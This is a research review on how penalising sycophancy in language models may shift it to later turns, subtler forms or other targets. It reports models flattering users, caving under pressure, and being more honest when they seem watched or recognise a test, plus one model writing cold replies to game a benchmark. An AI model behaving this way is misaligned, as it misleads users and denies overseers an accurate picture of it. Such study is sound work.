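Much of the research on sycophancy tests a single reply, or a reply followed by one objection. Training on similar examples could make a model honest at first without keeping it honest as the conversation continues. The long technical conversation in the table slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, which suggests that length alone is not the problem. How the user and the model interact seems to matter more.

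Sycophancy depends partly on how a disagreement reaches the model. *Sweet Talkers* cites a 2025 study by Kim and Khashabi, who found that models were significantly more sycophantic when a challenge came as conversational feedback than when it was framed as an evaluation task. A benchmark that asks a model to judge two written arguments could therefore miss sycophancy that appears when a user makes one of those arguments in a chat. Seo and colleagues also cite work by Hong and colleagues (2025), who measured sycophancy in multi-turn dialogues, as evidence that models are more sycophantic toward opinions stated in the first person.

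Yang and colleagues' escalating rebuttals showed that sustained pressure can be very effective, but users can also get a sycophantic response without arguing. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) points out that the usual tests add an opposing belief or a rebuttal and compare the result with the model's answer without that influence. When someone confides an experience or an idea, no such baseline exists, because the model's first reply is already a response to that person. Some researchers compare models' responses with people's instead, but a gap between the two may reflect faults other than sycophancy.

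Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of real conversations with pushback and 9% of those without, but the difference does not measure the effect of pushback exactly, because users choose when to object. If Claude flatters someone from the start, that person has little reason to push back, so the conversation is counted among those without pushback. Conversations with pushback may also be longer, which gives the grader more chances to find a sycophantic reply.

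Temporal displacement can even occur when a model is no more willing to give in than before. Consider 100 conversations in which the user starts with a false claim and objects to any correction:

| | Control model | Penalized model |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees in its first reply | 40 | 10 |
| Corrects the user at first | 60 | 90 |
| Gives in after the objection | 18 | 27 |
| Sycophantic at some point | 58 | 37 |

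In this invented case, both models give in to 30% of objections. The penalized model receives more objections because it corrects more users, so it gives in nine more times later. The penalty prevented 30 sycophantic first replies, but nine reappeared as later capitulations, for a WDQ of −0.3. A developer who counted only late capitulations would think the model had become weaker under pressure, and one who looked only at the share of objections that succeeded would conclude that no sycophancy had moved to later replies, so it is better to report both.

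The experiments described above could not detect this kind of movement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote the earlier conversation in advance, so the user's next message was never a response to the model's own correction. Anthropic's stress test started from conversations that had already gone wrong, so it shows how well a model recovers from flattery but not how long a model that starts out honest stays that way. To measure temporal displacement, a developer would have to let a simulated user respond to each model's replies and compare the penalized model with the control at several points in the conversation.

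Large automated audits come closer. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in which another model played the users and could adapt to what Mythos wrote. A judge scored the transcripts for sycophancy and several dozen other traits. But Anthropic lists very long interactions among the audit's blind spots, because it may take many turns to talk a model into something. The sessions were also mostly in English, so a problem that is worse in other languages would have little effect on the scores.

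### When a model is told that someone is watching

Developers can penalize sycophancy only in the conversations they grade. If a model can distinguish those from ordinary use, training could teach it to be honest when someone seems to be grading and to flatter users otherwise. This would be the hardest form of spatial displacement to detect, because the model would be honest in every test it recognized.

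The simplest way to look for such a difference is to tell the model that it is being monitored. Ruesink (2026) did this with Google's Gemma 4 26B in a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *The Impact of Stated Reasoning Monitoring on Sycophantic Response Tendencies in LLMs*. The model answered 625 trivia questions, each in four versions. In one version the user gave no opinion, and in the others the user suggested the right answer, suggested a wrong one, or doubted the right one. Ruesink ran every prompt twice, the second time adding the sentence "Your reasoning steps will be monitored."

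The notice had no significant effect on how often the model abandoned a correct answer to agree with the user. However, this happened less than 5% of the time even without the notice, which left little room for improvement. With about 450 questions in each comparison, the test could easily have missed a drop by half. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 4.6 points without the notice and 2.9 points with it. This difference was suggestive but not statistically significant.

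The notice did make the model's tone more neutral. On a scale from 1 to 3, where 3 is the most sycophantic, the average score fell from 1.39 to 1.28 when the user was wrong and further, from 1.78 to 1.44, when the user was right. Since agreeing with a correct user is not sycophancy, much of this change looks like a general shift toward a more neutral style. A model assigned the scores, and it matched the most common human rating on only eight of the 12 answers Ruesink checked with a survey.

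Seo and colleagues also found little effect on factual answers. They compared users who added "I will be evaluating your response" with users who said they always trusted AI expertise. Average accuracy differed by at most 2 percentage points, whether the user's suggestion was right or wrong. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) argues more broadly that AI agents change their behavior when a prompt describes them as observed. It calls this the "Synthetic Hawthorne Effect", after the same tendency in people. Ruesink's results on tone fit that idea, but a change in style can leave the answers just as sycophantic.

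### When a model infers that it is in a test

A written notice may matter less than what a model infers without one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple probes on the activations of six models to separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. In every model, the best probe scored an evaluation prompt above a deployment prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' activations therefore contain information about the difference, but this result doesn't show that the models act on it.

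Newer models can distinguish tests from real use very accurately when asked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Given pairs of real deployment data and a synthetic copy, Opus 5 identified the real one 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. But in one of the institute's evaluations, Opus 5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted only 9.8% of the time. The institute says it therefore can't be confident that good behavior in its evaluations represents behavior in deployment. Its tests concerned sabotage of safety research, but the same doubt applies to a sycophancy test that a model can recognize.

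Anthropic found a case much closer to sycophancy while testing Mythos 5.1. In a simulated conversation lasting many months, a user had come to depend heavily on the model for emotional support. The model behaved well, refusing to make major life decisions for the user and repeatedly directing them toward a therapist and other people. Anthropic then examined an early version of the model with a tool that translates internal activations into short text descriptions. One description was "scoring-maximizing model-written response to an emotional support prompt", although nothing in the conversation had mentioned grading.

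The model might have given a real person exactly the same advice, so the fact that it represented the conversation as a test doesn't show that the test caused the answer. The descriptions are also another model's interpretation of the activations, and Anthropic applied the tool mostly to transcripts that its monitoring had flagged, so they don't show how often the model represents conversations as tests. In the parts of training concerned with alignment, the model openly reasoned about a grader in about 5% of episodes by the end, but that figure excludes any recognition it didn't put into words.

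A more direct method is to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's document, doing this increased deceptive behavior more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. Sycophancy in Opus 4.7 had also halved in the stress test on relationship advice. The finding about deception doesn't show that this improvement would disappear outside a test, but researchers could check by repeating the stress test with the representation suppressed in both Opus 4.7 and a control model. If sycophancy in the penalized model then rose above the control's level, the penalty would have moved it from tests into ordinary conversations.

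## Movement to less visible forms of agreement

In tactical displacement, a penalized model keeps flattering the same users about the same things, but less openly.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues list seven forms that sycophancy can take in a response:

- Explicit agreement: the model openly endorses the user's position.
- Omission: it leaves out a relevant concern because raising it would be uncomfortable.
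- Implicit agreement: it hedges or asks leading questions in a way that signals agreement but leaves room to deny it.
- Giving way under pressure: it drops a sound position because the user objected, without hearing any new argument.
- Matched certainty: it sounds as sure or as doubtful as the user, whatever the evidence.
- Unwarranted deference: it leaves the judgment to the user when it should offer its own.
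- False balance: it hedges a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of people outside the conversation who disagree.

Suppose a user plans to sell sandwiches for $6 each, though they cost $7 to make, and expects to profit by selling a lot of them. An honest answer would point out that every sale loses $1, so selling more increases the loss. The table gives four invented sycophantic answers.

| Form | Answer | Would a detector of explicit agreement flag it? |
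|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | "This is a strong plan, and you're ready to launch." | Yes |
| Omission | "You'll need a food permit, a reliable supplier and a spot near some offices." | No |
| Implicit agreement | "Margins are often thin at first, and plenty of food businesses have grown through volume." | No |
| Unwarranted deference | "You know your customers best, so I'd trust your instincts on price." | No |

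All four answers leave the user thinking that the plan could work. If a penalty led the model to give the second answer instead of the first, the measured rate of sycophancy would drop, but the user would be no better informed and might open the shop sooner. The same detector would probably catch a model that gives in under pressure, since such a model usually ends up agreeing openly, but only if the test includes an objection.

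Real answers often combine several forms. In one of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' examples, a user wants to borrow $50,000 to invest in cryptocurrency. The model raises concerns, and the user replies that he has done his research and only wants help finding a good interest rate. The model then compliments him on his research and suggests lenders. In that reply, the model drops its position, praises the plan and stops mentioning the risk.

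### A grader that checks the claim first

Detecting an omission requires knowing what the answer should have contained. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader, a language model with detailed instructions, therefore first labels the user's claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of religion or values, or unverifiable. It also records how open the user seems to disagreement and how much harm would follow from wrongly agreeing or wrongly objecting.

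The grader then classifies the response as one of seven types, from most to least critical: strong challenge, soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission, implicit validation and explicit validation. Fixed rules combine the type with the information about the claim to determine whether the response agrees inappropriately. This lets the grader catch a model that never says the user is right but drafts a job application exaggerating the user's qualifications.

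Two checks compared the grader with human labels. In the first, three of the paper's authors labeled 299 responses, discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. The grader matched the majority on 275 of these, or 92.0%. In the second, five experts agreed on labels for 99 other examples, and the grader matched 92 of them, or 92.9%.

In the larger check, the grader flagged all 131 responses that most annotators called sycophantic, but also 24 of the 168 that most annotators considered acceptable. If a penalty made a model more tentative in harmless ways, this grader might therefore wrongly count some of that change as tactical displacement.

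Both agreement rates also cover only the yes-or-no question of whether a response agrees inappropriately. A test for tactical displacement must also identify the type of response, and the grader's remaining errors in the smaller check came mostly from confusing similar types, such as implicit and explicit validation. These errors rarely change the yes-or-no result, but they could hide a switch from explicit to implicit agreement.

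The grader cannot detect some sycophancy at all, because it needs a reference for what is true. It can check the sandwich prices, but not whether a poem deserves praise or whether someone should move to another city. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a grader may miss the same factual errors as the models it grades.

### Warm wording and accepted premises

Requests for personal advice rarely have a right answer, so researchers have looked for signs of sycophancy other than agreement with a wrong one. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) defines sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's self-image. Its ELEPHANT test measures five behaviors, none of which requires the model to endorse a stated belief. For example, a longboarder who has had several falls and was nearly hit by a car asks how to become more fearless. A model that only offers tips for overcoming fear has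 accepted the user's framing of fear as the problem, even though the fear may be keeping the user safe.

They compared eight models with people who had answered the same 3,027 requests for advice. These are the results for the four behaviors they measured on that set:

| Behavior | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures or empathizes without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedges or suggests instead of advising directly | 87% | 20% |
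| Proposes only ways of coping, not changes to the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 90% | 60% |

Models that were less sycophantic about facts did not always score lower on these behaviors. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest rate of social sycophancy, although an earlier study had found it the most sycophantic on questions with known answers. GPT-4o showed the reverse pattern. This comparison provides no evidence that a penalty shifted GPT-4o's sycophancy from factual to social, although its scores would fit that explanation.

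These detectors can also flag kindness as sycophancy. According to *FIGS* (2026), ELEPHANT's validation score responds to any acknowledgment of the user's feelings, even at the start of a correct, independent reply. GPT-5.6-Luna wrote deliberately cold replies to minimize ELEPHANT's scores. The replies passed, but most failed a separate test for an appropriate amount of validation. A developer who penalized a model using the validation score could make the model colder without making it more honest.

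*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) found a similar problem when human-written answers were reworded to show first that the writer had listened. Nearly every reworded answer registered as validating or more positive, and scores for indirect language and accepted framing also rose. A penalty that taught a model to correct people more tactfully might therefore raise its measured social sycophancy. That increase would look like tactical displacement even if the corrections were as clear as before.

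*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that would separate these cases. A response is sycophantic only if the user has signaled a belief, preference or self-image, the response shifts toward that signal, and the shift makes the response less accurate, less independent or less complete. Sympathy in place of a correction meets all three conditions, but sympathy before a correction doesn't meet the third. The paper applies the rule to only 48 examples, so it isn't yet clear how consistently people can apply it.

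### Sycophancy inside a model's reasoning

Many models now reason step by step before they answer. This can help them notice that the user is wrong, but it can also help them argue for what the user wants to hear. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested which effect is stronger, using about 3,000 objective questions (from mathematics, science exams and common misconceptions) and about 3,000 subjective ones (on moral dilemmas, social attitudes and argument quality).

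They gave each question to six models in three versions. One contained no suggestion, one added that the user thought a particular answer was right, and one attributed that answer to a Stanford professor. The suggested answer always differed from the one the model gave without a suggestion, and on objective questions it was always wrong. The models answered each version either directly or after reasoning. The table shows how often the models switched to the suggested answer on objective questions they had originally answered correctly.

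| Model | User's suggestion: direct answer | User's suggestion: with reasoning | Professor's suggestion: direct answer | Professor's suggestion: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |

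Reasoning reduced sycophancy in five of the six models, often by more than half. The sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave in more often with reasoning. The increase was larger on questions it had originally answered wrongly, where the rate rose from 25% to 45% after a user's suggestion and from 37% to 57% after a professor's.

On subjective questions, reasoning increased sycophancy in three of the six models, not just one. In Feng and colleagues' counts, the number of sycophantic answers after a user's suggestion rose from 41 to 649 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 891 to 1,264 for GPT-3.5 and from 276 to 399 for Gemma 2. It fell for the other three models. Reasoning therefore seems to help most when a question has a correct answer.

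A lower sycophancy rate did not always mean better answers. With reasoning, Llama 3.1 chose an option that was neither its original answer nor the suggested one in 31 to 37% of cases, up from about 4%. Feng and colleagues see these choices as a sign of independent thought, but a third option is wrong whenever the original answer was correct.

The reasoning showed few outward signs of sycophancy. In the three open-weight models, adding a suggestion to the prompt changed the average length of the reasoning by less than 7% and barely affected sentence structure or sentiment. This evidence is limited because the comparison included all responses to prompts with a suggestion, even those in which the model didn't follow it. These honest responses could have masked differences in the sycophantic ones.

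The arguments behind the sycophantic answers were often faulty. Three doctoral students examined 200 of them, and GPT-4o used their categories to label the rest. On objective questions, the most common fault was a sudden reversal, in which the reasoning supported a different answer, or none, but the model concluded that the user was right. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact. On subjective questions, the usual fault was one-sidedness. One user asked whether a novelist should stop writing torture scenes if he felt guilty about enjoying it, and suggested that he should. Qwen 2.5 agreed and gave five considerations, none of which made a real case for continuing.

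Any argument that reaches a wrong answer must contain an error or a gap, so these faults do not prove that a model was rationalizing. Researchers could test for rationalizing by checking how often the same faults appear in wrong answers to prompts without a suggestion. The faulty arguments also do not show displacement, because a model that answers with a single letter cannot give a one-sided argument, which leaves no earlier rate to compare with.

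The results may not hold for current models. All six models were released by early 2025, and most reasoned only when prompted to. But o3-mini reasons before answering even when the user asks for a direct answer, so its two conditions may have differed less than intended.

*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) studied four small models trained to reason. In one conversation, a user whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami suggested a wrong answer about tectonic plate boundaries. The model began by reasoning correctly. It then mentioned the village, wrote that it was leaning toward the user's answer, and did not return to its correct reasoning.

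To find such turning points, Duszenko had the model complete its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it. He called a sentence a sycophantic anchor if including it lowered the share of correct final answers by at least 50 percentage points. In the model he examined most closely, 87% of sycophantic responses contained at least one sentence with an effect this strong, compared with 13% of correct responses. About 41% of the anchors contained plausible but false reasoning, and another 22% treated the user's suggestion as a requirement to meet.

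Probes on the models' activations were 74 to 85% accurate at distinguishing these sentences from those that committed the model to a correct answer. For the strongest anchors, they did better than text-only detectors. Sycophancy that is hard to see in the wording may therefore still be detectable in the model's activations, though Duszenko did not test whether the probes would keep working if a developer used them in training.

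### Counting subtle forms before and after an intervention

These studies show that subtle forms exist and that simple detectors miss them, but not that a penalty makes them more common. Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2025), in *Beacon*, come closest to testing this, although they changed the model's behavior by means other than a penalty. Each item in their benchmark pairs a user's message with two prepared answers, one principled and one sycophantic, and the model has to choose the better one. They sort the wrong choices by what made the sycophantic answer appealing: emotional comfort, a polite tone, polished writing, or hedging that avoids disagreement.

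They then applied activation steering to Qwen 2.5 7B. This method adds a fixed vector to the model's activations as it runs, without any training. They calculated the vector from the difference between its activations when paired with correct and with incorrect choices. Accuracy rose from 67% to 76%, and the mix of errors changed:

| Appeal of the sycophantic answer | Errors before steering | Errors after steering |
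|---|---|---|
| Emotional comfort | 7 | 2 |
| Hedging | 4 | 7 |
| Polite tone | 3 | 2 |
| Polished writing | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 11 |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that steering seems to shift sycophancy toward softer, more cautious forms. They emphasize that hedging rose from 27% of errors to 64%, but much of that increase occurred because other errors became rarer, which raises hedging's share. The counts are more informative. Taken at face value, five fewer emotional errors and three more hedged ones would give a WDQ of −0.6.

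The evidence can't support that number. Each set had only 45 items, and a difference as large as four against seven would arise by chance about half the time. The items before and after steering were also different, so the second set may have contained more tempting hedged answers. And because both answers to each item were written in advance, steering could only change which one the model chose, not turn an emotional answer into a hedged one.

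Pandey and colleagues also gave each model an instruction aimed at its most common kind of error and retested it on the same 75 items. They describe a "whack-a-mole" effect, in which suppressing one kind of sycophancy brings out another. The clearest shift toward hedging was in Cohere's Command R+, where hedged errors rose from six to 12 while emotional errors fell from three to two. But hedging was already this model's most common error, so its instruction was meant to reduce hedging. The increase therefore looks more like the instruction backfiring than like displacement.

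The other examples are weaker. The paper reports that Llama 3.1 8B began making errors of tone after the instruction, but tone already accounted for 37.5% of the model's errors in the paper's own baseline results. For Mistral 7B, the change from tone to emotion is one error out of ten. Most of the models simply became less accurate.

Cheng and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o is more suggestive. They added instructions to counter each kind of social sycophancy, and every ELEPHANT score fell significantly. But when they read the answers, the model often challenged users' framing only superficially, and less helpfully than people did. Challenging a framing requires thinking about the user's situation, and acceptance of framing was harder to reduce than reassurance and hedging, which are mostly matters of wording. A superficial challenge could pass a detector without helping the user, but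 the paper gives only examples of the problem and does not count how often it happened.

None of these studies trained a model against open agreement and then compared its omissions and hedged answers with those of an unpenalized control. A developer could run this test with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader by giving both models the same false claims and counting each of the seven response types. If omissions were more common in the penalized model, and a check by hand confirmed the difference, that would be tactical displacement. The developer would need to compare each type's share of all responses, not its share of sycophantic responses. If a penalty cut open agreement from 60 responses to 10 and omissions from 40 to 30, there would be fewer omissions, but their share of sycophantic responses would rise from 40% to 75%.

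Until someone runs that test, the best clues come from what training rewards. Sycophancy can shift into an undetected form only if that form keeps earning reward, and Cheng and colleagues found that this varies by form. In three preference datasets, the preferred answers to personal questions contained more reassurance and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing. A penalty on open agreement could therefore plausibly push a model toward soothing or noncommittal answers, but is less likely to push it toward accepting the user's framing. The models also already accepted that framing in 90% of their answers, so most of the acceptance a developer finds after a penalty would have been there before it.

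## Movement to other users and other things to flatter

A model penalized for agreeing with false claims might start to overpraise the user's work, plans or character instead. This target displacement can also happen between groups of users, if a model becomes more honest with one group and more flattering toward another.

Whether penalizing one kind of sycophancy also reduces other kinds depends partly on how the model produces them. If they all depend on one internal mechanism, weakening it should reduce them all, an effect called diffusion of benefits. The penalty may leave the other kinds unchanged if each has its own mechanism.

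Separate mechanisms alone would produce residue rather than displacement. A penalty on agreement will increase praise only if it makes praise more worthwhile than it would be without the penalty. Suppose that before training, a model agrees with a false claim in 20% of its answers and, independently, praises the user in 30%. If the reward triples the odds of agreement and separately triples the odds of praise, then 56% of the trained model's answers will contain praise, whether or not a penalty eliminates agreement.

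But suppose raters only want to feel good, and either agreement or praise is enough for that. Any answer with at least one becomes three times as likely, relative to an answer with neither. Praise will then appear in 48% of answers without a penalty and 56% with a penalty that eliminates agreement, because the penalty leaves praise as the only way to earn the reward. The WDQ is about −0.26.

### Agreement and praise inside a model

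*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) compared three behaviors. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, while in genuine agreement it repeats a true one. In sycophantic praise, it gives the user an exaggerated compliment, such as "You are fantastic", whether or not it agrees. The questions covered arithmetic and simple facts, and the analysis included only those the model could answer correctly on its own.

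For each behavior, they computed a direction in the model's activations by averaging the activations over examples that showed the behavior and subtracting the average over examples that did not. They compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a similarity of about 0.99, which fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The early layers seem to represent only whether an answer agrees with the user, while later layers also represent whether the user is right. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both kinds of agreement in every layer.

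The behaviors might still change together even though their directions differ, so Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered three models along each direction. The table gives the average change in the intended behavior, in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviors in parentheses.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
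| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The side effects were small except when Llama was steered toward praise. The paper concludes that each behavior can be amplified or suppressed without affecting the others. But the main tests only increased sycophantic agreement and praise. The models almost never repeated a false claim on questions they could answer correctly, so the tests suppressed genuine agreement instead. They don't directly show what happens to praise when a developer suppresses sycophantic agreement.

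In a more relevant test, Vennemeyer and colleagues erased the directions for one behavior from the activations and could still detect the others in later layers. They also steered Qwen3-30B toward or away from one behavior after removing the directions for the other two, and this still selectively changed the intended behavior. Both results support the idea that the behaviors have separate mechanisms, but neither shows whether a model praises users more once it stops agreeing with their false claims.

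The separation was less clear in realistic conversations. When users kept pressing a false assumption, steering Qwen3-30B toward sycophantic agreement made it stop challenging the assumption 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for steering toward genuine agreement. But both kinds of steering led to similar increases in the number of times the model reversed its position (0.14 and 0.10), and neither affected praise.

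The experiment is also weaker evidence about overpraise of a user's work than about flattery of the user. A compliment attached to an arithmetic answer is easy to separate from the answer, but praise for a bad business plan is harder to separate from agreement, because calling the plan strong endorses the user's belief that it will work.

Even if different kinds of sycophancy have separate mechanisms, one method could still reduce several of them. Earlier researchers had changed sycophancy with a single direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with several kinds at once. Likewise, penalizing the sycophancy a detector finds could reduce more kinds if the detector is built from examples of many kinds, rather than only from examples involving false claims.

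### Where the mechanisms overlap

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found more overlap. They put Gemma 2 9B in 948 situations involving social pressure and gave it one of three personas: one that agreed out of warmth, one that flattered people to win approval, and one that agreed to avoid conflict. All three shared a dominant direction in the model's activations and relied on many of the same attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Of the 96 heads they tested, 26 were specific to the warm persona, meaning that disabling any one of them disrupted that persona more than the other two. No head was specific to either of the others.

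Even so, Jain and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is not a single tendency. From layer 14 onward, a simple probe distinguished the personas perfectly, although their written answers were much harder to tell apart. The model also had more than one way to produce each behavior. Removing a persona's main directions had less than 7% of the effect of disabling the whole layer.

This conflicts less with *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* than it may seem. The personas differed in why they agreed with the user, not in what they flattered. A model could use the same components to agree out of warmth or to avoid conflict, but different ones to praise the user. The results also come from only one model.

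Models can represent two similar kinds of sycophancy in much the same way or quite differently. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in about a false fact with adopting a user's opinion. The internal directions for the two had a similarity of 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B but −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, steering along the factual direction changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 percentage points, compared with 11 for the opinion direction. Opinion sycophancy changed by 59 points with the opinion direction and 19 with the factual one.

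A penalty on agreeing with false facts might therefore also reduce agreement with opinions in Gemma but do much less in Llama. In Llama, Baez and colleagues reduced factual sycophancy to 9% and opinion sycophancy to 7% by steering the two separately, compared with 11% and 14% using one combined direction.

A model may even use different components to give in on the same question, depending on what the user says. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found a small set of early attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that carried the user's stated opinion. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same for multiple-choice and open-ended questions. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer. Training a model not to agree with users who name a wrong answer could therefore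 fail to stop it from giving in to users who only express doubt.

Such experiments don't always find a direction that controls the behavior. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding none for giving in to pushback. It also cites work in which probes could identify sycophantic answers, but steering worked only through a few attention heads.

### Measuring flattery of people and their work

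Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that people use the word "sycophancy" for behaviors as different as agreeing with a false claim, praising too much and withholding criticism. A lower "sycophancy" score therefore can't rule out target displacement.

Social sycophancy, which ELEPHANT measures, covers many of these behaviors. The concept draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who used "face" to mean the value people derive from their self-image. A model can protect a user's face by affirming them or by not challenging them. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, someone left bags of trash hanging from a branch because a park had no bins. GPT-4o commended their intention to clean up, while a human reader pointed out that the park expects visitors to take their trash home.

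Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, revised the benchmark and tested 11 models instead of eight. They kept the measures of validation, indirect language and accepted framing, and added a test of whether models side with whoever tells the story. For the first three, GPT-4o labels each response 1 if it shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average difference between the model and people who answered the same prompts:

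*S* = average of (*s*_model − *s*_human).

On general requests for advice, the models' average validation score was 0.50. For 3,777 statements with questionable assumptions but no human answers, the benchmark uses 0.5 in place of the human label. A model that accepted every assumption would score 0.5, and one that accepted half would score 0.

To test whether models side with whoever is speaking, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the author not at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each account from the other person's point of view. On average, the models told both people they were not at fault in 48% of cases. The test is useful because a model that simply had different moral standards from Reddit's readers would still have to side with one person. But a rewritten account may leave out details that made its narrator look bad, so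 clearing both people may sometimes have been reasonable.

ELEPHANT does not directly measure praise, so a developer who used only ELEPHANT could miss a shift from agreement to praise. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measure how far the praise in a response exceeds what the user deserves, given the quality of the contribution and the user's expected ability. A child who solves 5 + 5 deserves more praise than a mathematics professor who does. Their measure ranked a response that people had judged excessive above an acceptable one 92% of the time, compared with 76% for a measure based on social sycophancy.

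Tests based on factual questions could miss it too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 0.3% of responses about chemistry and 1.3% about economics, but 41.9% about moral reasoning. GPT-5.4's rate on moral reasoning was 53.9%. Models mostly overpraised what the user had written, for example by calling an ordinary argument unusually nuanced. Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message raised GPT-5.4's overall rate of excessive praise from 7.1% to 15.2%. A good buffer set would therefore include users asking for the model's opinion of their mediocre arguments.

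Human raters may not penalize every kind of flattery equally. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people rate conversations with chatbots. The ratings formed three related groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People tended to view a chatbot unfavorably if they saw it as obsequious but favorably if they saw it as excited. If raters penalize open flattery but still reward enthusiasm, training could replace one with the other. However, these ratings describe how people perceive chatbots, so they can't show whether the behaviors share a mechanism inside the model.

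### Removing one kind and testing the others

The most direct test of whether reducing one kind of sycophancy also reduces others is in Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. In two models with billions of weights each, they looked for the weights that contributed most to giving in to users about facts, then pruned 1,000 of them by setting them to zero.

To choose the weights, they collected 512 responses in which the model had given in. They estimated the effect of removing a weight *w* as

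−*w* · ∂ℓ/∂*w*,

where ℓ is larger when the model is less likely to give the sycophantic response. A high value means that removing the weight should discourage the response. They left alone the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers. As a control, they also pruned 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model.

The table shows the results as percentages. Lower scores mean less of the behavior.

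| Behavior | Llama 3.1 8B: original | Llama: targeted pruning | Llama: random pruning | Qwen 2.5 7B: original | Qwen: targeted pruning | Qwen: random pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in about facts | 57.4 | 37.5 | 57.4 | 51.3 | 29.4 | 50.8 |
| Gives positive feedback on math answers, arguments and poems | 49.4 | 49.9 | 54.5 | 42.2 | 47.9 | 45.9 |
| Social sycophancy in open-ended advice (three ELEPHANT behaviors) | 93.7 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 96.3 | 94.7 | 96.0 |
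| Reverses a moral judgment under pressure | 33.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 54.0 | 52.0 | 53.0 |

Targeted pruning greatly reduced giving in about facts, but positive feedback hardly changed in Llama and rose by 5.7 points in Qwen. Random pruning also raised Qwen's score, by 3.7 points, so the rise is weak evidence of displacement. The test also appears to have been small, since the published percentages fit a sample of 74 math answers, 22 arguments and 28 poems. If that was the sample, targeted and random pruning in Qwen differed by only three responses out of 124.

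The social sycophancy scores were already above 90%, so they could not rise much, but they also barely fell. This suggests that most of the other sycophancy was left over from before.

One possible explanation is that the pruned weights affect how much a model relies on claims in its prompt. When Shapira and colleagues selected weights using only claims from credible sources, with no opinion from the user, 30% of those weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama matched the original set. The overlap was 1% or less for a control based on recalling facts. A user who asks for feedback on a poem may make no claim, so making the model rely less on claims wouldn't necessarily make its feedback more critical.

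Pruning also differs from a penalty because it removes part of the model without rewarding any new behavior, so the model can't learn to replace agreement with praise. The experiment is good evidence that these kinds of sycophancy don't depend on the same few weights, but training with a reward could still move sycophancy from one kind to another.

A system prompt telling the models to avoid being overly agreeable and to point out apparent errors had wider effects than pruning. Positive feedback fell from 49.4% to 25.3% in Llama and from 42.2% to 29.1% in Qwen, but social sycophancy stayed above 95%. Some of the lost praise may have been deserved, since the score doesn't measure whether the work was good.

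### From one group of users to another

No published study appears to have compared a model's sycophancy toward different groups of users before and after a penalty. Researchers have compared groups, but without testing the effect of a penalty, so whether a penalty moves sycophancy between groups is still unknown.

Models agree inappropriately much more often with people who seem unwilling to hear disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar pattern in the preference data, where the labels favored agreeable responses more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. A penalty just large enough to cancel the reward for agreeing with open-minded users could therefore leave some reward for agreeing with closed-minded ones. The remaining sycophancy toward closed-minded users would be residue, not displacement, unless it rose above the level in a control model.

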